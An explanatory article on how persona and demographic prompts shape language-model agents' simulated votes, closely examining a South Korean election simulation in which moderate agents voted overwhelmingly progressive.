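# How persona and demographic prompts distort the political choices of language-model agents

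## How a language model is made to answer as a voter

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models to imitate voters. They give the model a persona prompt, which describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person. They then add a survey question or a ballot and record the reply as that person's answer. Each simulated person is called an agent, and using many agents' answers in place of a survey of people is called silicon sampling.

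Simulated electorates often come close to real overall results but are far off for particular groups, such as political moderates. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), a simulation of South Korean elections, the agents designed as moderates voted for progressive candidates 97% of the time.

### From text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Changing the text changes the probabilities. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is more likely than "bananas". After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". Persona prompting relies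 on the same effect. Putting a sentence about being a strong Republican before "In 2016, I voted for" makes one candidate's name more likely and the other's less likely.

Researchers can then let the model write its reply and count the replies over many runs, or they can read the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates' names. A 60–40 leaning is visible in the probabilities after a single run, but it shows up in the counts only if the replies also split 60–40, and with current chatbots they often don't.

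A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good replies, and often on people's ratings of its replies. This further training, called instruction tuning, makes the model follow instructions such as "answer as a 58-year-old from Ohio", but it also seems to narrow the answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they reversed the percentages, its single answer changed to B. Yet it gave the 70–30 split correctly when they asked it to describe the split in one reply.

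Jang and colleagues also compared three small tuned models with their own base versions, and in each family the tuned model deviated further from the requested split. The base models did not match the split well either, so tuning probably worsens an existing weakness. When the researchers asked the same persona the same real opinion question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical for 57% of the persona–question pairs.

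Chat systems also divide their input into two parts. The developer usually writes the system prompt, which comes first and gives instructions for the whole conversation. The user prompt is the message from whoever is asking. Developers generally train models to follow the system prompt if the two conflict. The designer of a simulation normally writes both, and may put the persona in the system prompt and the ballot in the user prompt, or put everything in one message. The model continues a text that contains both parts, so a persona in either place can change the vote, though perhaps not by the same amount.

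### One voter, three prompts

Carol is an invented voter, a 58-year-old school secretary in rural Ohio. A researcher who wants a language model to vote as Carol in a Senate race could send it any of these prompts.

| Type of prompt | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Default prompt | "A Democrat and a Republican are running for the Senate. Which one do you vote for?" |
| Demographics-only prompt | "You are a 58-year-old white woman in rural Ohio. You finished high school and work as a school secretary." Then the same question. |
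| Full persona prompt | The demographic lines, plus: "You call yourself a moderate but lean Republican. You follow politics only around elections. You voted Republican in the last Senate race." Then the same question. |

The default prompt gives the model no persona and doesn't say who is asking. The model usually answers anyway, but Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, advise against reading its answer as its own politics. A model's stated positions depend heavily on wording, on the role it is told to play and on its settings, so the researchers treat each model as having a family of answer patterns instead of one ideology. Across 43 models, they also found that an overall score near the centre tended to result from strong positions that cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to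 the right of committed Republicans on another.

The demographics-only prompt is an example of demographic conditioning, which gives the model traits such as age, sex, region and education and leaves it to infer a vote from them. Many real women who fit Carol's description vote each way, and the prompt doesn't indicate which way Carol would vote.

The full persona makes the task much easier, at least in the United States. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in approval of the president and in which party people back for Congress. (They work with Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the answer.) A model given Carol's party and voting record can get her vote right by repeating them. Much of the high accuracy reported for a simulation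 may therefore come from information already in the prompt.

### Who wants simulated voters

Real surveys are slow, expensive and short of willing respondents. Morris and colleagues estimate that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. By contrast, Argyle and colleagues ran one of their simulated studies for $29.

Some pollsters are interested but cautious. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe agents that Gallup and the AI company Simile build from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. They think the agents might help test questionnaires before fielding and model people who are hard to reach, but they rule out using them for Gallup's published population estimates. Ipsos is building and testing synthetic respondents with a Stanford laboratory. *It’s kind of like magic*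 (Key, 2026) reports on opinion-research companies that are turning to synthetic voters, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) covers the prospect of campaigns running focus groups made up entirely of them. Social scientists have larger ambitions. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) list simulated studies of war and governance, but add that the most faithful copies of individuals have needed two-hour interviews with the people copied.

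Some of the best results with simulated respondents come from consumer research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated customers reproduced the ranking of products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own rankings when asked twice. Smith (2026), however, concludes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

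### Where the method came from

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in a 2022 preprint, which they published in a journal the next year. They started from a problem: the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model trained on their text will give a skewed national vote. Their remedy was to split the vote into two parts:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

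Here V is a vote and B is a background, or set of traits. P(B) is the share of the population with that background, and P(V | B) is the chance that a person with that background casts that vote. The researchers take P(B) from a representative survey of real people and use the model only to estimate P(V | B). This corrects a skewed mix of backgrounds but not errors in how the model predicts people with a given background will vote. Most of the later criticism concerns P(V | B).

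Argyle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3, a base model, with first-person life descriptions taken from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The descriptions included party and ideology. For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the simulated vote matched the respondent's reported vote 85%, 87% and 89% of the time. Among strong partisans the figure was 97% in each year. Among self-described moderates it was 77% or 78%, and among independents who lean to neither party it was 53% in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues treated the independents as an exception to a strong overall pattern. They noted that political scientists also find such people hard to predict, because they are the most torn between the parties, the least informed and the least likely to vote.

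Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, examined how models answer when the prompt doesn't describe a person. They put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income people. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, and one of them typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, so its approval of Joe Biden was nearly unanimous. Telling a model which group to imitate usually improved the match a little, but by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that were badly represented at first were still represented less well than the others.

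Bisbee and colleagues challenged the use of personas in surveys more directly in 2024. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they found that synthetic answers varied far less than those of real respondents, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Synthetic partisans were also warmer to their own side and colder to the other than the people they represented.

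### Three ways to be wrong

Simulated voters can be too partisan, too uniform, or shifted to the left or right, and these are different faults. A shift is a difference between the simulated group's average answer and the real group's average in one political direction. Suppose that real moderates in some country split 50–50 between a progressive and a conservative candidate, while a simulation's moderate agents split 97–3. The simulated group has shifted 47 points toward the progressive.

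The agents also agree with one another far more than the real moderates do, so variation is lost. For a vote between two candidates, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share voting for one of them. Here it falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among the real moderates to 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.029 among the agents. The wrong average and the lost variation occur together in this case because a group can't move from an even split to a lopsided one without becoming more uniform. On a five-point rating scale, all the variation can be lost while the average stays exactly right. This would happen if the real moderates spread themselves evenly over the scale and every agent picked the middle.

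Agents can exaggerate a group's political leaning only if the group has one. Suppose real progressives vote 85–15 for the progressive candidate and real conservatives vote 85–15 for the conservative, but the agents vote 99–1 in both groups. The agents caricature both groups, but if the groups are equal in size, the errors cancel and the national total doesn't change. The moderates, who split evenly, have no leaning to exaggerate, which is one reason to study them separately from partisans.

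Language models can greatly exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers about their confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in simulated Americans' answers. Larger models did no better. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also found exaggerated differences between demographic groups, along with some answers that look nearly universal.

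Morris and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The model pulled every party group toward an even split, making Republicans not right-leaning enough and Democrats not left-leaning enough. They had asked the model for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, which may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports both patterns in one study. Three leading models compressed the gaps between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

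A shift can also run to the right. Verasight used one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models to simulate 14 Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections, so the results could not have been in the training data. The forecasts were 5.7 points too Republican on average, compared with 3.8 points for polling averages from the same date.

### What "moderate" can mean

Surveys often ask people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, with "moderate" in the middle. Someone who picks "moderate" may hold centrist views on most issues. But a voter who wants both much higher taxes on the rich and mass deportations may well pick it too, and will come out near the centre if a researcher averages the two positions. Others pick it because they take little interest in politics and the middle seems safe. People who answer "don't know" haven't placed themselves on the scale, but an analyst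 who needs a number for everyone may put them in the middle.

Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views, and an ongoing dispute among political scientists about the rest. One group of researchers concludes that most apparent moderates hold centrist views on individual issues. Their critics argue that this result comes from the statistical model the group used, and that most American voters are better described as holding a mix of strong, opposing views.

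These people would vote differently. The centrist might choose the less extreme candidate, the voter with mixed views might vote on whichever issue dominates the campaign, and the uninterested one might stay at home. The word "moderate" in a persona prompt doesn't distinguish between them or specify a party or an issue. Models also seem poor at producing indecision. In Verasight's first experiment, Morris and colleagues got essentially no "don't know" answers from their personas on a question about housing rules. In the Senate test, the errors were largest among the young, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

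So a moderate agent's vote has to come from traits in the prompt other than the label, the candidates' names and parties, or the model's leaning when it isn't told whom to imitate. Any of these might favour one candidate only slightly. In a sample of real people, a slight tendency gives a split of something like 55–45, but a tuned model that returns its most likely answer nearly every time can turn it into a landslide.

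## South Korean elections: why moderate agents voted progressive

South Korea has enough moderate voters to decide a close election. The progressive camp, led by the Democratic Party, competes for them with the conservative camp, whose main party has changed its name several times and is now the People Power Party. Voting also depends heavily on region. Gyeongsang, in the southeast, votes conservative and Jeolla, in the southwest, votes progressive, often by enormous margins.

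In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Sungwoo Kang, an engineering researcher at Korea University, tests how language models handle this electorate using a simulation he built called Dynamo-K. The study covers the presidential elections of 2017, 2022 and 2025, the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, and the 2022 races for provincial governor and big-city mayor. It uses four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, EXAONE-4.0-32B from South Korea's LG, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer models.

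### Building 5,000 voters

Each run uses 5,000 agents, which Kang draws from a 2% sample of the 2020 census. The sample contains 794,342 records of people of voting age and supplies five traits: age, sex, province, education and marital status. These could combine in 7,616 ways, of which 5,790 occur in the census. Each province gets agents in proportion to its adult population. A program then uses rules and probability tables to assign each agent an occupation, income level, housing type, religion, main news source and strength of regional identity. For example, it is more likely to assign an office job to a 25-year-old graduate in Seoul than to an 80-year-old in the countryside.

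The census doesn't record anyone's politics, so Kang takes that from the Korean General Social Survey, an academic survey with 21,055 usable answers from 2003 to 2023. Its respondents place themselves on a five-point scale, which Kang reduces to conservative, moderate and progressive. An agent's chance of getting a given orientation is the share of matching respondents who chose it:

P(o | a, s, r, e) = N(o, a, s, r, e) / Σ N(o′, a, s, r, e)

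Here o is the orientation, a the age group, s the sex, r the region and e the level of education. N counts respondents, and the sum runs over all three orientations. If 20 respondents match an agent and eight of them are moderates, the agent has a 40% chance of becoming a moderate. If fewer than five respondents match, Kang uses the figures for the whole region or, failing that, the national ones. The answers span two decades, which is a weakness because a 30-year-old agent's orientation is based partly on the answers of people who were 30 in 2003 and are now past 50.

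Agents also receive five scores between 0 and 1 for their views on government responsibility, the economy, social questions, national pride and reunification with North Korea. On the economy, progressive agents average 0.72, conservatives 0.28 and moderates 0.50. The moderates' other averages are also about halfway between the two camps, so these scores don't explain why moderate agents voted progressive.

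Kang then changes the size of the groups. The academic survey produces a split of roughly 34% conservative, 33% moderate and 33% progressive. It doesn't let people answer "don't know", and Kang argues that this pushes unsure respondents toward one side or the other. Gallup Korea does accept that answer, and its long-term figures come to 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive if "don't know" counts as moderate. (Kang calls the moderates larger than the other two groups combined, but 48 is less than 52.)

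To reach a split of 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive, Kang relabels some conservative and progressive agents as moderates, starting with those who don't hold their orientation strongly, and moves their belief scores 30% of the way toward the moderate average. About 750 of the 5,000 agents have to change group, so nearly a third of the 2,400 moderates began as conservatives or progressives. The relabeling can't explain a progressive landslide among the moderates, because slightly more of the relabeled agents had been conservative than progressive.

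In the full version of Dynamo-K, the system prompt describes the agent and the user prompt describes the election. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning, names a candidate and gives a confidence score. If the model never gives a valid name, Kang records an abstention.

### Two rates and a muddle over labels

Kang's best-known figure is that 97% of moderate agents in the first version of the simulation voted for progressive candidates "across all tested elections". Kang doesn't break this rate down by model and election or print the prompt that produced it, so readers can't tell whether the agents were told to be moderate or only given a set of demographic traits.

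The second figure, 82%, is better documented. It comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part was doing. Kang cut the prompt down to a single instruction, which tells the model to pretend to be a Korean voter with certain demographic traits and choose a candidate. Qwen3 and EXAONE then voted in five of the six elections with this demographics-only prompt. (Kang left out the 2022 local races.)

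Kang uses the name "vanilla" for two different conditions. In the abstract and conclusion, Kang attributes the 97% to a "vanilla" prompt and the 82% to demographics alone. In the body, the "vanilla" prompt is the one that produced the 82%, and it includes demographics, while the 97% comes from the initial configuration. Someone who reads only the abstract would conclude that adding demographic traits to a bare prompt lowered the rate from 97% to 82%, but Kang reports no experiment that makes that comparison.

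The demographics-only prompt also apparently never tells an agent that it is a moderate. The orientation exists in Kang's records, where it serves to sort the votes afterwards, but the model sees only a person of a certain age, sex, region and so on. These are the shares of moderate agents that voted for the Democratic Party or its candidate:

| Election | Actual winner | Qwen3 | EXAONE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
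| 2017 presidential | Progressive | 99% | 75% |
| 2020 parliamentary | Progressive | 100% | 99% |
| 2022 presidential | Conservative | 98% | 86% |
| 2024 parliamentary | Progressive | 2% | 100% |
| 2025 presidential | Progressive | 70% | 96% |

In six of the ten runs, at least 96% of the moderate agents voted progressive. The average across all ten is lower, at 82%, but would be 91% without the 2024 Qwen3 run, in which almost all the moderate agents voted conservative. In the previous parliamentary election, with the same kind of prompt, all of Qwen3's moderate agents had voted progressive.

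The ablation covers only two models, although Kang describes the progressive lean as robust across all four. The demographics-only prompt picked the right winner in seven of ten runs. Always picking the progressives would have been right in eight, because they won four of these five elections.

### From moderate votes to an election result

Suppose an election has two candidates, every agent votes, and the conservative and progressive agents all stay loyal to their side. Let m be the moderate-to-progressive rate, meaning the share of moderate agents that vote for the progressive. The progressive's share of the total vote, in percent, is then

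26 + 48m

If moderates split evenly (m = 0.5), the race is tied. The progressive wins 65.4% of the vote at m = 0.82 and 72.6% at m = 0.97. Kang writes that a rate of 97% would make a conservative victory "structurally impossible". This is nearly true, since moderates alone would give the progressive 46.6% of the vote, and the progressive would still win if 85% of the progressive agents defected.

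Under the formula, raising m by one percentage point adds about half a point to the progressive's share and takes the same amount from the conservative, so the margin moves by almost a full point. The conservative Yoon Suk Yeol beat the progressive Lee Jae-myung in 2022 by 0.73 points, so a one-point error in how moderates vote would have been enough for a simulation to predict the wrong winner.

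The assumption that partisans are fully loyal is wrong about individuals but has little effect on the total. The National Barometer Survey's *전국지표조사 통계표* (2022) gives results from 2,013 telephone interviews that four South Korean polling firms carried out about a week before that election. Among self-described progressives, 69% backed Lee and 14% backed Yoon, while among conservatives, 70% backed Yoon and 15% backed Lee. These defections nearly cancel, so including them in the formula, and ignoring smaller candidates, changes its first term only from 26 to about 26.2.

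The size of the partisan groups makes more difference. *2022年韓国大統領選挙と「分極化」の行方* (Asaba, 2022), an analysis of the election and of polarization in South Korea, cites that year's exit poll by the country's three main broadcasters, which put voters at 31.4% conservative, 39.5% moderate and 21.6% progressive. If the remaining 7.5% count as moderates, as "don't know" does in Kang's scheme, the middle comes to 47%, very close to the simulation's 48%. But conservatives outnumber progressives by almost ten points in the poll, whereas the two groups are equal in the simulation. With the exit poll's groups, the progressive candidate, who lost the actual election, would still win by a landslide, with 67.2% of the vote if 97% of moderates vote for the progressive and 60.1% if 82% do.

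All of this assumes that partisan agents vote for their own side. With the demographics-only prompt they evidently didn't, and Kang's error figures make it possible to check. Kang measures each run by its mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual vote shares, in percentage points. The simulated ballot for 2025 had two names on it: Lee Jae-myung, who really won 49.4%, and the conservative Kim Moon-soo, who won 41.2%. Qwen3's moderate agents gave Lee 70%. With loyal partisans, Lee's total would have been 59.6%, and the error would have been

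(|59.6 − 49.4| + |40.4 − 41.2|) / 2 = 5.5 points

Kang reports an error of 15.5 points, which implies that about 69.6% of all agents voted for Lee, almost exactly his share among the moderates. In the EXAONE run, the error of 41.3 points likewise implies that about 95% of all agents voted for Lee, compared with 96% of the moderates. In Qwen3's strange 2024 run, the error of 49.1 points implies that roughly 96% of all agents voted conservative, including nearly all the progressives.

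In these runs the conservative, moderate and progressive agents voted more or less alike, as one would expect if the model had no information about their politics. The 82% is therefore the average result of asking two models to guess a Korean adult's vote from demographic traits, counting only the agents Kang had labelled moderate. It is not really a finding about moderates. The 97% may be different, because Kang's description leaves open whether the first version of the prompt stated each agent's orientation. If it did, that figure would show that models turn the word "moderate" into a progressive vote, which would be a more specific fault.

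### Where the progressive votes came from

When the prompt doesn't reveal a voter's politics, the model's own leaning may determine the vote. Kang favours this explanation for the 97%, and cites earlier work that found a left-liberal lean in some model families.

The demographics-only runs give it a good deal of support, because the traits in the prompt should have pushed many agents toward Yoon. In the National Barometer Survey, people in Daegu and North Gyeongsang, in the southeast, preferred Yoon to Lee by 60% to 23%, while those in Gwangju and Jeolla, in the southwest, preferred Lee by 72% to 10%. Older voters also favored Yoon, who won 67.1% of those aged 60 and over in the exit poll that Asaba cites. A model that used these patterns to predict each agent's most likely vote would have had most of the older agents in the southeast vote for Yoon.

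In that election, 98% of Qwen3's moderate agents voted for Lee. About a quarter of South Korean adults live in the southeast. Even if every moderate vote for Yoon had come from there, fewer than one in ten of the region's moderate agents would have voted for him. The most informative traits in the prompt had almost no effect on the vote.

The candidates' positions don't explain the moderate agents' progressive votes either. Asaba describes a pre-election survey in which researchers used 14 policy questions to place voters and candidates on a scale from 0 (most progressive) to 10 (most conservative). The average voter scored 5.09. Yoon scored 5.12, which was closer to the centre than Lee's score. An agent in the exact middle that chose the closer candidate would have voted for Yoon.

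However, a fixed preference for progressives can't explain every result. Qwen3's rate fell from 100% in the 2020 parliamentary election to 2% in 2024. Both ballots listed party stand-ins, such as "Democratic Party candidate", instead of real people. The conservative party had a new name by 2024, and the political background in the prompt was presumably different too. EXAONE voted 100% progressive on the same 2024 ballot. The 2% doesn't look like a table error, because Kang also records the wrong winner and a very large error for that run, which both fit a conservative landslide.

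Perhaps Qwen3 has no firm preference between the parties when the prompt includes so little about the voter, and some detail of the ballot led nearly all the agents to vote the same way. Listing the parties in the opposite order, or using the old party name, would test this, and a run of 5,000 agents costs only about $0.25. Kang doesn't report such a test for the demographics-only prompt, or discuss the 2% at all.

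Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included the election results, which may have biased them toward the winners. Kang suggests this as one reason why the simulation exaggerated the progressive Moon Jae-in's victory in 2017. But the demographics-only results fit this explanation poorly. Both models gave the progressive a large majority in 2022, when the conservative won, and Qwen3 voted conservative in 2024, when the progressives won. Qwen3 also voted 70% progressive in the June 2025 election, whose result can't have been in its training data because Alibaba released the model that April.

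Kang also tested hindsight more directly, using the full prompt and the 2017 race. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote in that election but only 0.9% in the simulation. Kang then moved Ahn to the top of the candidate list, described his promises in as much detail as those of the two leading candidates, and rewrote the background to present a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%. The model's knowledge of the outcome hadn't changed, so it can't have been the main reason for his low share. Kang made the three changes together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Still, the result shows that the description of an election can shift a large part of the simulated vote, which makes the ballot text a more likely cause of Qwen3's reversal in 2024 as well.

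### How sampling can enlarge a small lean

Neither explanation so far accounts for how uniform the votes are. Part of the reason may be the way the program draws its words.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words over unlikely ones. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likelier option more. If a model gives one candidate a probability p and the other 1 − p, then at temperature T the first candidate's chance becomes

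p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Kang set the temperature at 0.5, which squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that leans 60–40 toward the progressive would then vote progressive about 69% of the time (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)). The 60–40 split is hypothetical, since Kang doesn't report the models' probabilities for the candidates' names.

The calculation also shows that a single choice at temperature 0.5, the setting Kang used, can make a lopsided vote more lopsided but can't turn near-indifference into near-unanimity. It turns a lean of 68% into 82%, but reaching 97% takes a lean of 85%. Reaching 97% from 60–40 would require a temperature of about 0.12.

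A small initial lean may also grow as the model reasons. In the full version of the simulation, the model writes its reasoning before it names a candidate, and the program draws every word of that reasoning at the same temperature. If the opening sentence happens to mention a voter's worries about housing and welfare, the next one is more likely to praise a progressive's plans, and by the end the model may be almost certain to name the progressive. This seems plausible, but we can't tell how much it contributed without the probabilities at each stage.

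Instruction tuning probably matters too. If a tuned model gives the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did for Jang and colleagues, the probability it assigns to that answer may already be close to 1 before temperature scaling.

Sharpening also can't determine which side the agents favor. If half the agents had leaned slightly conservative and half slightly progressive, a low temperature would have pushed them apart and left the total near 50%. For the total to reach 98%, nearly all the agents must have leaned the same way to begin with, including the 70-year-olds in Daegu. The most likely explanation is that the model's own leaning and the wording of the ballot determined the direction, while tuning and sampling removed most of the disagreement. Hindsight seems to have played a smaller part.

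### How real moderates voted

After a rewrite of the prompt, the moderate agents' average rate of voting progressive fell to 59%. Kang judges these agents against an even split, which the paper describes as the expected behaviour of genuine swing voters. But the Gallup Korea figures that Kang uses measure how many moderates there are, not how they vote, and moderates need not be equally likely to choose either side.

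An even split was roughly right for 2022. In the National Barometer Survey, 35% of self-described moderates backed Lee, 39% backed Yoon and 14% backed Ahn, who was running again. Among moderates who chose Lee or Yoon, about 47% chose Lee. People who couldn't place themselves on the scale divided similarly, with 33% for Lee and 35% for Yoon, so pooling them with the moderates makes little difference to the split. They were less decided, though, as about 21% named no candidate, compared with 9% of moderates.

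Ahn soon withdrew and allied with Yoon. Lee's share of the three candidates' moderate support would have been 40% if all of Ahn's moderate supporters had moved to Yoon, and 56% if they had all moved to Lee.

The exit poll points toward the upper end of that range. Lee won 49.6% of the votes that went to the two main candidates, even though the poll found more conservatives than progressives, so he must have led among the rest. His share of this middle group would be about 56% if partisans defected at the rates in the National Barometer Survey, and about 60% if none defected. This agrees with Asaba's view that Yoon had a favourable electorate but failed to win over enough moderates and independents.

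Real moderates also changed their minds during the campaign. Asia Business Daily's *37% of Voters Say "I am Centrist"* reports a January 2022 poll in which centrists preferred Lee to Yoon by 30.9% to 24.3%. Lee's share of the support for the two men was therefore 56%, nine points higher than in the survey at the start of March. The same centrists slightly preferred Yoon's party to Lee's, and more of them wanted a change of government than wanted the governing party to stay in power. A model predicting a moderate's vote would have got different answers depending on which of these attitudes it used.

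Moderates clearly favoured the progressives in the 2025 election, which followed President Yoon's removal from office. Financial News' *Lee Jae-myung surpasses 50% in bilateral match* (2025) reports a Gallup Korea poll of 1,004 people from late May, about ten days before the vote. Lee had the support of 57% of moderates in the full field and 61% against Kim alone. His share of the moderates who chose one of the two men may have been higher, because the other 39% probably includes people who chose neither. Qwen3's rate of 70% for that election is therefore not far from the truth, although the model reached it by treating every kind of voter the same. EXAONE's 96% is far too high.

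The 2017 result alone limits how many moderates could have voted for Moon, who won with 41.1% of the vote in a field of five. If 48% of voters were moderates and 99% of them had chosen him, as Qwen3's agents did, they would have given him 47.5% of the total vote, more than he actually received. If he won all the progressives and no conservatives, he needed only 31% of the moderates. A smaller left-wing party took 6.2% of the vote, and if all of that came from progressives, his share of the moderates rises to 44%. Either way, most moderates chose somebody else, and the centrist Ahn was an obvious option for them.

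Two-way comparisons miss voters of this kind. *균열의 재구성* (*Ideological Cleavages and Voter Choice*), a study of the 2025 election, uses answers to policy questions to place voters on two scales, one for the economy and security and one for social and cultural issues. On the first scale, supporters of the two main parties overlapped considerably in the middle. Voters for Lee Jun-seok, a third candidate who won 8.3% of the vote, were also concentrated there, but they were distinctly conservative on the second scale. Kang's main simulation of that election left Lee off the ballot, so agents modelled on his supporters had to choose between the two main parties' candidates.

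The right benchmark therefore depends on the election and on the rest of the simulated electorate. To reproduce the close result of 2022, the moderates have to split almost evenly if there are equal numbers of loyal conservatives and progressives, as in Dynamo-K, but lean toward Lee if the groups match the exit poll. For 2025, putting Gallup Korea's 61% into the formula gives 26 + 48 × 0.61, or 55.3%, which is within a point of Lee's real share of the two-candidate vote, 54.5%, while an even split among moderates would have given a tie.

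## South Korean elections: what the revised prompt fixed and what it left

Kang rewrote the prompt after nearly all the moderate agents had voted progressive. The new version reduced the share of moderates voting progressive to 59% on average and made the predicted vote shares much more accurate. But it predicted no more winners correctly than the demographics-only prompt did, and it still made large errors for regional strongholds, young voters and third candidates.

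### Four changes to the prompt

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* describes four changes. One names a party for partisan agents, so a conservative agent's description now says it likes parties in the People Power Party's lineage. Korean parties change names often, and Kang doesn't rely on a model to identify which side each one is on. Another change describes moderate agents as independents who have voted for both progressive and conservative candidates, and who weigh a candidate's personal qualities, economic record and scandals more than ideology.

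The other two changes instruct the model to judge as a real Korean voter with this profile would, "not from the AI's perspective", and to vote in line with the agent's orientation. Under the second instruction, conservatives should naturally prefer conservative candidates, progressives should prefer progressive ones, and moderates should compare the two fairly without leaning toward either camp.

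Kang added the line about the AI's perspective to stop the model from expressing its own values, but the line may have little effect. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes research in which models told to play a user slip back into an assistant's long, polite, explanatory replies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested a similar kind of instruction. They told models to play personas who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. The researchers asked two of the models 96 questions each about whether the persona knew such an item, and neither model ever answered yes. Yet across five models, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. A model can therefore follow an instruction when describing the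 persona but not when making a judgment.

### Before and after

Kang compared the full prompt with the demographics-only prompt in ten runs. Each cell below lists the demographics-only figure first and the full-prompt figure second. Error is mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Election | Qwen3, moderates voting progressive | EXAONE, moderates voting progressive | Qwen3, error | EXAONE, error |
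| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 presidential | 99% → 95% | 75% → 91% | 31.6 → 13.3 | 18.8 → 12.5 |
| 2020 parliamentary | 100% → 56% | 99% → 67% | 46.5 → 5.3 | 44.8 → 4.1 |
| 2022 presidential | 98% → 45% | 86% → 28% | 48.2 → 2.1 | 26.1 → 6.4 |
| 2024 parliamentary | 2% → 44% | 100% → 63% | 49.1 → 4.4 | 46.4 → 3.3 |
| 2025 presidential | 70% → 74% | 96% → 32% | 15.5 → 7.1 | 41.3 → 12.5 |

On average, the moderate-to-progressive rate fell from 82% to 59% and the error from 36.8 to 7.1 points. Both prompts picked the right winner in seven of the ten runs. The full prompt corrected the other prompt's wrong picks in both 2022 runs, but it picked the wrong winner in Qwen3's 2020 run and EXAONE's 2025 run, which the other prompt had gotten right.

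In one passage Kang writes that moderate agents now split about 50–50, but the rates range from 28% to 95%. They rose in three runs. For Qwen3 in 2024 this was an improvement, because the earlier rate of 2% was a conservative landslide. In the other two runs the rates were already high, at 75% and 70%. Still, the average distance from an even split fell from 42 points to 20, so the revised prompt made the moderates less lopsided overall.

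The fall in the error is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Kang's calculation seems to leave out candidates who receive no votes from the agents. If every agent had voted for Lee Jae-myung in 2022, the average error over the three candidates would have been 34.4 points, yet Kang reports 48.2 for Qwen3. Including the missing candidates would take at least two points off the 36.8, which still leaves a large improvement.

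### What produced the improvement

Much of the change came from the partisans, who had voted much like the moderates under the demographics-only prompt. If every partisan stays loyal, Lee's percentage of the vote is 26 + 48m, where m is the fraction of moderates who vote for him. The totals under the full prompt match this formula almost exactly. For Qwen3 in 2022, m is 0.45, and both the formula and the simulation give Lee 47.6%. For 2025, the formula gives 61.5% and the simulation gave 61.3%.

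In the Qwen3 simulation of the 2022 election, the revised prompt lowered Lee's share from about 98% to 48%. If partisans had voted loyally but 98% of moderates had still voted for Lee, his share would have been 73%. So roughly half the correction came from telling the conservative agents that they were conservative.

Kang did not test the four changes separately. Compared with the demographics-only prompt, the full prompt also states the agent's orientation and views, adds details such as occupation and religion, and describes the campaign as seen from the agent's province. Any of these might have mattered more than the line about the AI's perspective. Running all 16 combinations of the four changes on five elections and two models would cost about $40 at Kang's price of $0.25 a run.

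A second problem is that the prompt partly dictates the result it is supposed to produce. It tells moderates that they have voted for both sides and mustn't lean toward either, so a more even split is weak evidence that the model understands moderate voters. Simply forecasting 50% for each of the two main candidates gives an error of 2.0 points for 2022, against 2.1 for Qwen3, which is Kang's best result. Over all five elections, the error of this 50% forecast averages about 5.5 points, if we count only the two main parties in the parliamentary years, compared with 6.5 for Qwen3 and 7.8 for EXAONE.

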